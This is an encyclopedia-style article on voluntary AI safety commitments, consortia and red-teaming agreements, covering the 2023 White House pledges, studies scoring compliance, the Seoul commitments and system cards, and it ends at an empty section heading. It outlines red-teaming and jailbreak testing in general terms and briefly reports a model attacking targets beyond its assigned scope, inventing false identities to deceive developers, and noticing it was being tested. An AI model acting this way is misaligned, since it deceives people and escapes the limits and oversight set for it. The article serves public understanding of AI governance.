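# Industry safety consortia and voluntary red-teaming agreements in AI governance

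## What safety consortia and red-teaming agreements are

Industry safety consortia and voluntary red-teaming agreements are arrangements in which companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) share safety information with one another, promise to test their models for dangerous behaviour, or let outsiders do some of that testing, without being legally required to. They mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. In the best-known early case, the Biden administration obtained eight promises on safety, security and public trust from 15 companies in 2023. Apple became the 16th in 2024. Later pledges include the commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The European Union and several US states now legally require some of the same activities,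 so a company can use a single safety test to help meet a voluntary commitment, a contract and a law.

### Red teaming and pre-deployment evaluation

In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a realistic attack on a system to find its weak points. Red teaming an AI model means attacking or probing it to find harmful abilities, unsafe behaviour or ways past its safeguards. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers, are meant to stop it from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions.

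"Red teaming" is a loose term, and a company that pledges to red-team its models could mean any of several practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledged a lack of clarity about the definition in its October 2023 brief *What is red teaming?*, which describes what its members did under that name. Microsoft had more than 50 of its employees probe its Bing chatbot in weekly rounds. OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals to test GPT-4. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions meant to provoke another into offensive replies.

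Anthropic's contribution to the same brief describes a test of whether a model could give dangerous biological help, which the company ran over six months in 2023. Domain experts and the company first defined which routes to harm worried them most, what obstacles an attacker would face, and which tasks would reveal whether the model could remove those obstacles. Biosecurity experts then probed the model for more than 150 hours. Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak it (to get round its safeguards with specially crafted prompts) and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that covers the public product. The results would establish a national security risk only if the model gave precise and reliable information across a variety of tasks, not just one alarming answer.

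Pre-deployment evaluation is a broader term than red teaming and covers all testing of a model's abilities and safeguards before its release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* lists red teaming alongside benchmarks and controlled trials. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks, usually scored by machine, that are used to compare models with each other and over time. Controlled trials measure "uplift", the danger that a model adds, by comparing the results of people who attempt a risky task with the model's help with those of people who have only a web search.

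Developers first test a model without safeguards, using every available means to find the limits of its capabilities. They then add safeguards and test those. A model that refuses every harmful request in the later test may still contain dangerous knowledge that a new jailbreak could expose. The description "tested before release" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version the testers had.

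### Consortia, commitments and testing agreements

A safety consortium is a standing body through which competing firms share safety information, fund research or set common practices. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* has published briefs on how to set danger thresholds and when to run tests. Members also share some information only among themselves. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats against them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing this information does not in itself give outside testers access to any member's model.

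A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a firm to make and that carries no penalty of its own. The 2023 White House commitments are an example. In the first of the eight, companies promised internal and external red teaming for risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A firm can make such a promise without joining any organization or naming who will do the external red teaming.

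A testing agreement lets a government body, a rival or an outside evaluator test a firm's model with the firm's consent. An outside evaluator is a tester or auditor whom the developer does not employ, though the developer may pay for the work. The two most important government bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that UK AISI and two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested Anthropic's newest model in November 2026, before its release.

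### One model from test to published document

Firms tell the public about these tests in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a firm's published policy naming the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. A system card, which some firms call a model card, accompanies a particular model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes such cards as technical reports on how a system is developed, evaluated and deployed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is an example of how the tests and the two documents fit together.

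OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction. To see whether its model Astra qualified, OpenAI ran automated benchmarks and then had the model try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra built working attacks on both. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. By then the company had delayed parts of the development and release by several weeks to strengthen safeguards, and it initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of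 testers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests by outside organisations. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in sealed environments without internet access. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested biological knowledge on several versions of the model, including one trained without refusals. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks with grey-box access, in this case a special interface that showed them at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A jailbreak counted as serious only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model skilled enough to be useful to an attacker, which OpenAI measured on a benchmark of software exploits. None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met both criteria. OpenAI's own automated search, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal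 safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and the company then added countermeasures. The two results are not strictly comparable, but the difference in access probably explains part of the gap.

OpenAI considered the outside results but made the decision itself. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI chose the stricter label based on its own expert tests. An internal advisory group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for launch. The card's section on safeguards against severe misuse publicly summarizes a longer internal report, leaving out details that could help attackers.

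A firm may write much the same card to satisfy a law. A disclosure framework is a set of rules or expectations, voluntary or legal, about what firms publish or report on safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrates how voluntary and legal frameworks overlap. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in external evaluators under a compliance document it wrote to meet California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Readers cannot tell from a test result alone whether Anthropic would have sought it without those rules.

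### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

The names of these arrangements reveal little about their strength. Four questions are more useful.

- What is promised? The wording can decide whether a promise applies at all. In July 2023 the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than anything yet released by anyone. By September the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in companies that trailed the leaders. Thresholds can be just as slippery. Of the biology tests on Anthropic's newest model, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that it had not crossed the company's higher danger level but complained that nobody outside knew what score would have.
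- Who checks? It may be the firm itself, a rival, an outside evaluator, a government or nobody. The time and access that the checker gets matter as well. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Because the model also often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.
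- What is published, and who decides? Simula's review compared system cards for openness and verifiability and did not test the models. Readers without access to a model can judge how complete and consistent a card is, but they have to take most of its measurements on trust.
- What follows a breach? In a voluntary scheme the usual answer is bad publicity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, describes enforcement under industry self-regulation as resting on reputation, contract and pressure between firms. Under a statute the answer may be a fine.

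### Why firms join and why they fall short

Reputation is the most obvious motive. Customers, employees and governments prefer a company that looks careful, and a promise made at the White House attracts attention. Rivals also face common threats. Someone who finds a way past one company's safeguards may well try it on another company's model, so a warning from a competitor is useful. An accident at one company also harms the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the AI industry to nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and argues that AI firms share an interest in keeping the public's trust and avoiding an "AI winter", a collapse of investment and enthusiasm in the field.

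Other motives concern the law. The 2023 signatories said they would keep their promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, and a firm may hope that a credible promise makes legislators less eager to act. If legislators act anyway, they can conveniently start from practices that industry has already developed. The Frontier Model Forum has drawn on its experience to advise that incident-reporting rules should define incidents narrowly and allow time for analysis. That may be sound advice, since vague rules could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, but it would also reduce the work required of the Forum's members.

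A firm that has joined can still find its promise hard to keep. Testing takes staff and computing power, and a bad result can delay a product while competitors release theirs. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), on the labelling of AI-generated content, argues that firms are unlikely to keep up voluntary measures that bring costs or strategic risks unless something compels them. Free riding makes this worse, because each firm bears the full expense and delay of its own caution, while the whole industry benefits from fewer accidents, including firms that spent nothing.

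*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that good intentions would not fully solve the problem because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. As more well-meaning actors decide separately with imperfect knowledge, it becomes more likely that one of them will make a harmful mistake. If six firms each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Sharing test results should lower that figure, which is an argument for consortia, though competition law and distrust between rivals limit how much firms share. The paper instead proposes giving the policing to an insurer.

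### The case for and against voluntary measures

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out the arguments for and against voluntary commitments before scoring the 16 signatories on their public record. In favour, they argue that voluntary measures let companies test different ways of meeting a goal, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. Voluntary measures can also take effect sooner. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as promises that the companies would act on immediately, whereas a statute must first pass a legislature.

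The argument from flexibility has some force because safety tests become obsolete quickly. In the Astra card alone, OpenAI retired several cyber and biology evaluations, some because models were scoring near the maximum and others because the tests were flawed. A law that prescribed those tests by name would already be out of date. If rules are tried out in practice before they become binding, the tests they require are more likely to measure something.

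But Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for non-compliance. A company can decline to take part, claim to take part and do nothing, carry out half of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can verify. Often nobody is assigned to monitor compliance. Even a well-meaning company may struggle, because voluntary measures are less likely to change markets and supply chains, and some safety measures need many firms to act together. A public promise can also create the impression of significant action when nothing has changed. This last criticism is the most serious, because a promise that reassures legislators without changing companies' conduct could leave the public worse off than no promise.

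The flexibility that lets a firm replace an outdated test also lets it weaken an inconvenient one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes voluntary commitments as circular because the laboratories alone define safety, judge whether they have met their definition, interpret the results and revise the commitments. *Beyond Training* rates self-regulation the weakest of the four governance scenarios it compares, chiefly because some safety claims mean little unless a trusted third party certifies them.

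The criticism of circularity applies more to a bare promise than to a testing agreement. UK AISI found that Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, attacked targets outside its assigned scope and invented false identities to deceive software developers, and OpenAI published these findings in its own system card. But under a purely voluntary arrangement, OpenAI could have refused to give the institute access.

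## The 2023 White House commitments and how far firms kept them

Seven companies made the first commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. Some of the 16 trained the most capable models in the world, while others mainly sold software, chips or data services, but all accepted essentially the same eight commitments.

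### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a three-page text, groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. In short, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
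3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numerical values that make up a model) against hackers and insiders
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws
5. develop watermarks or other means of telling whether audio or images are AI-generated
6. publicly report their models' abilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
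8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The first promise commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" and lists five areas that need significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber abilities; the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. Companies must draw on independent experts for every major public release within the pledge's scope. The text sets no standard for how much red-teaming is enough.

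The second promise is weaker because companies promised only to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". A firm could attend preparatory meetings for years and still claim to be keeping the promise. The same commitment includes joining a forum that develops shared standards, which is much easier for a firm than telling a rival about its own model's dangerous capabilities.

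Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they also applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that this excluded any new system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth.

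The word "current" was also ambiguous. If it meant the frontier of July 2023, the pledge would cover nearly every leading model released since. If it meant the frontier at the time of each model's release, the pledge would cover only models that beat all others, and a company that stayed in second place would never have to red-team its models. The September version avoided that problem by comparing each new model with the signatory's own best model, but it still exempted a company's smaller models and any successor that only matched the previous model.

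The administration created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done, though it said it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities. Officials presented the pledge as temporary. In KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, calls it "a bridge to where we need to go". Officials conceded that some companies were already doing part of what they had promised. Most of the July signatories already ran internal red-teaming, so the main change was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

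### Sixteen firms scored on their public record

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of whether the companies kept these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House text, and applied them to all 16 companies. The indicators included three for red teaming, four for information sharing, three for the security of model weights and seven for public reporting. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, media reports and outside analyses did not count.

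Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Coin tosses would produce about 50% agreement on yes-or-no questions, so the disagreement was considerable. The researchers attribute much of it to the vague wording of the commitments and to uneven detail in the companies' documents.

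OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with four, or 13.3%. Wang and colleagues report slightly different averages in different places, but their argument doesn't depend on the difference. The version in the proceedings of the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society gives 53.3% in its results, which is the figure to cite, and 54% in its abstract. An earlier version gives 53%, and the abstract on the proceedings' website gives 52%.

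The seven original signatories scored as follows. The last three columns show points earned out of those available.

| Company | Overall score | Red teaming (of 3) | Information sharing (of 4) | Weight security (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Google | 76.7% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
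| Meta | 66.7% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the later signatories, IBM scored 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere about 43%. Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 36.7%.

Google, for example, scored two out of three, or 67%, on red teaming. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for internal red teaming because it had described a company-wide red team and, in its technical report on the Gemini models, in-house tests for security, safety and privacy failures. It received the point for external red teaming because it had taken part in a public red-teaming event and worked with a small set of independent groups. It missed the point for coverage because the Gemini report, though it discussed a broad range of risks, including chemical and biological ones, did not discuss the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems.

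Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all five areas in the White House text. Microsoft and Meta lost the coverage point partly because the scorers found no evidence of tests for self-replication. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the same gap at both companies. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to it.

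Companies scored lower on the more demanding parts of the information-sharing commitment. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Nine earned the point for sharing non-public information with other companies, and seven for belonging to a forum that circulates information about risks. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

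Weight security had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five earned no more than two points each, for a total of eight out of 48 available points. The results section of the published paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right because it would require 11 points.

Companies also scored low on third-party reporting, the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, averaging 34.4%. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a company that offers bounties has good reason to advertise them. Even a company with a bounty programme might exclude the most important flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, and that the commitment was worded loosely enough to allow this.

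### Disclosure and conduct

The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies may also be prudent to say little about weight security, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without putting themselves at risk. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected.

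The study gave Amazon zero for external red teaming, but it may have missed evidence that the company complied. The scorers wrote that they had found no relevant evidence, yet in a note on another indicator they recorded that Amazon had reported using external red teaming without giving the results. In January 2025, four weeks after the study's cut-off date, Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, that it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for its Nova models, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as deception by the model.

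Scores can also be too generous. OpenAI received full marks for red teaming, but Transformer reported that an unnamed whistleblower had told the *Washington Post* that the company squeezed internal testing of its GPT-4o model into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The scorers excluded media reports, so this account could not affect the result. They also checked only whether red teaming took place, not how good it was. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that outsiders didn't know the results of the companies' red teaming or exactly what they were testing for.

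Companies whose main models produced neither audio nor images automatically received all four points for labelling such content. Apple received none of these points because its models did produce such content, and it earned only four points in total. It had also signed only five months before the cut-off. Each indicator carried equal weight, so red teaming made up just 10% of the overall score, and IBM scored 53.3% without earning any red-teaming points. The scores for individual commitments are therefore more informative than the ranking.

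The study's lack of a baseline is a harder problem, because measuring what the pledge achieved requires knowing what the companies would have done without it. Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so some of the practices they counted may predate the pledge. Internal red teaming is a likely example, since most of the July signatories already did it when they signed. The researchers do not claim to have measured the pledge's effect. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed anything because of it.

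The same caution applies to the study's most striking pattern. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports that are meant in part to help firms comply with voluntary commitments. But there are several other explanations:

- Membership itself could earn a company two points, for sharing information with other firms and for belonging to a forum that circulates information about risks. That accounts for at most 6.7 percentage points of a gap of about 34.
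- The members are large developers with the staff to run tests and write long reports, and the commitments were designed with such companies in mind.
- Companies that already cared more about safety, or about being seen to care, may have been more likely to join. Amazon and Meta became members only in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off.
- All six members also signed the pledge in the first round. Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, and its low score of 36.7% fits the idea that membership matters, but a single company cannot separate the effect of membership from those of size and resources.

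### The public red-teaming event at DEF CON

The Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge was held in August 2023, within weeks of the first signing, at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Attendees tried to make several companies' language models misbehave. The event was an early, visible example of companies letting outsiders attack their models. It helped Google earn its external red-teaming point, and Wang and colleagues also cite participation as evidence of external red teaming for Anthropic, Cohere and Meta.

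Cohere's single red-teaming point rests entirely on a weekend event at a convention in August 2023. This is a lenient reading of a commitment that calls for a detailed programme of red teaming, with independent experts, for all major releases. The event could not have tested the models that companies released in 2024. The scorers were stricter with IBM, which had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but received no point because it had not explained how the work was done. Hiring a contractor to test a particular model before release seems closer to what the White House asked for than taking part in a convention event.

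A large, varied crowd at a public event is good at finding biased answers, falsehoods and simple jailbreaks, because most people can recognise them. But few convention-goers could judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen was correct, and no company could responsibly give a crowd the access to a model without safeguards that such a test needs. Anthropic's biology tests used specialists to examine this kind of risk. Companies earned the point for external red-teaming regardless of what testers found or whether the company fixed it.

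### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, many of the same companies signed a narrower pledge, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), which dealt with AI-generated content made to deceive voters. More than 40 countries were due to hold elections that year. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that 20 companies signed at the launch and agreed to take "reasonable precautions". Their eight commitments included assessing their models for election risks, detecting and labelling deceptive content, sharing good practice, and being open with the public about their policies.

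A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined how the Munich accord's signatories, by then 27, had followed through. The center asked companies that had also signed the White House commitments for a statement on each pledge. Its published ratings cover only the accord and do not score the White House commitments, though the two overlapped substantially. When the accord appeared, the center observed that many of its pledges were the same as, or close to, promises that half of the companies had already made to the Biden administration.

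The reviewers examined three opportunities for companies to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website in September, and the center's own request in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website or answered the center. Across all three, the companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4% of their commitments. Only six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded every time.

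For each commitment, a company could be rated "met", "partly met", or "not met or no information provided". The overall table used the company's best rating from any of the three occasions. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which explains the method, states that the reviewers did not check companies' claims against outside information. Google received a "partly met" for a general statement of support for media literacy, but a "met" for its letter to Warner, which listed specific actions, including a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking.

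As in the study of the White House pledge, a company could receive a bad rating simply for disclosing nothing. Companies that submitted no report accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. Their failure to disclose is harder to excuse here, because the signatories had promised transparency and had received direct requests for information. The review is more lenient than Wang and colleagues' study in one respect, since a company could earn credit by describing its actions in a private letter instead of pointing to published documents. Neither method could detect whether a company had described its conduct inaccurately.

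The replies also show how loosely a company could interpret its promises to the White House. In a letter that the center released alongside Amazon's, Google listed its progress on each of the eight commitments. Under information sharing, it mentioned contributing to a government programme that gives researchers access to AI resources, helping to develop a safety benchmark, and signing the Seoul commitments of 2024. These may be worthwhile, but none involves warning a rival or a government about a dangerous ability, and the last is another voluntary pledge. Meta had similarly cited its public documentation as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because they required companies to share more than was already public.

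The Brennan Center acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. That does not show that the accord worked, since nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it. For future accords, the center recommends detailed reporting requirements and independent audits. A board of outside experts would supervise the audits, and signatories would pay for them through a common fund. This goes further than the six-month reports that Wang and colleagues propose, because auditors could check whether the reports were true.

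### What became of the commitments after January 2025

The White House commitments had no set end date, unlike the Munich accord, which was tied to the 2024 elections. By early 2025, Just Security was writing about the end of the accord's time frame and what should replace it. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' voluntary promises. Eight days after the change of administration, Amazon wrote to the Brennan Center that it was still investing in safety and security in line with the commitments.

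In principle, the promises still stand. The companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the clause does not specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that EU or American state rules have already replaced some of its promises, while a critic could reply that a pledge to the federal government lasts until there is a federal law. No body has the authority to settle the question. The administration that promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities has left office, and outsiders now rely largely on what each company chooses to publish. The best example Wang and colleagues found was a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, though they stress that such a page does not prove compliance.

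## The Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the documents firms publish

The White House commitments obliged companies to report on their models, but not to say in advance what would make them hold one back. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, added that obligation. Each company promised to name the risks it would find intolerable, to test for them, and to publish its plan as a safety framework.

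Sixteen companies signed at first, nine of which had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The British government last updated its listing, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025 to add later signatories. Four companies joined after the summit, including Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, bringing the total to 20.

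### What the companies promised in Seoul

The policy database AGORA keeps a copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its core is a procedure that each company promised to follow:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close the model is to them.
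3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold, and carry on only if the company judges that the remaining risk is low enough.

If no safeguard can achieve that, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House text contained nothing similar. The promise is also unusual because it covers development, which matters because a dangerous model can be stolen, or cause harm inside the company, before release.

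The companies choose their own thresholds, however, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They can base them on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where the model is used. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text does not specify who should assess this. Like the July 2023 White House text, the commitments leave out models that trail the most advanced ones.

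A clause near the top weakens the pledge further. Because the science is young, companies may change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided they publish their reasons. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy, so on a literal reading a company could drop even that promise by publishing an explanation.

The disclosure terms are similarly loose. Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. The signatories also reaffirmed the eight White House commitments, almost item by item, as current best practice. This extended the commitments to companies that had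 not made them in Washington.

### Who published a framework

The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul meeting. Naver and Magic followed in the summer of 2024. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the deadline.

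METR, the outside evaluator, compares these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The March 2025 edition lists 12 companies with a published policy: the eight named so far, plus Cohere, G42, Nvidia and xAI. That left eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, without one a month after the deadline.

Even the count of 12 is generous, because it includes xAI. In February 2025 the company published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had missed its own deadline. xAI published the final version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline, and kept releasing models in the meantime.

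No one at the Paris summit held companies accountable for missing the deadline. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the organisers had removed almost all discussion of risk from the programme. Companies presented their safety frameworks at side events that participants had hastily arranged in hotels around the city. The governments that had announced the deadline imposed no consequence for missing it, and outsiders such as METR and journalists checked whether companies had met it.

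### How assessors graded the frameworks

Publishing a framework is weak evidence of its quality. The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, a French nonprofit. It scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how well each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how well it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every other framework would still score only 52%.

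Nearly all the companies had the same important gaps. They did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, had no systematic way of looking for unknown risks, and did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development. The last gap concerns one of their main promises in Seoul. The low percentages partly reflect the standard used, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods and AI companies only a few years, but a company can specify when it would pause development without a mature science of risk.

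The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company survey. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, with scores of 2.67 and 2.31 on a scale where 2.0 is a C. Google DeepMind received a C with 2.08. xAI, Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud received a D−. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

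SaferAI's researchers scored only the commitments in the documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy. The index's panel also considered conduct, but its grades depend heavily on the judgement of eight people, chosen by an institute with strong views. Both assessments still put the best companies well short of a good mark, and the index also shows a wide gap between the top three and the rest.

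### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

The public usually learns whether a company followed its framework for a particular model only from the model card, so the card's timing matters. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 shows how much discretion the pledges left companies.

Google had promised the White House to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases within the pledge's scope. In Seoul it had promised to be open about how it applied its framework and to explain any outside involvement. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, without a model card, first to paying subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025 and within days to free users.

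Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental" (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Doshi said Google would publish the card when the model became generally available, and that it had already done internal safety tests and adversarial red teaming.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics found it thin, and Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, pointed out to TechCrunch that it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google had published to meet its Seoul commitment. On 28 April, Google published a longer version that covered the framework's tests and referred to external testers without naming them. Its technical report in June disclosed that a Gemini 2.5 model had reached an early-warning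 level for cyberattack ability, though not the danger threshold.

In an open letter in August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model. Google told *Time* magazine that it was honouring its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had helped check Gemini 2.5.

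Google has a case under the wording of the Seoul commitments, which do not mention model cards and set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because a model's risks depend on who can use it and what it can do, and the label changes neither. If the label were enough, a company could postpone its report indefinitely while millions of people used the model. Google eventually published much of what critics wanted, so the pledge, or the criticism it made possible, probably had some effect. The public still had to wait five weeks to learn how the company had applied its own framework.

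### How firms have revised their frameworks

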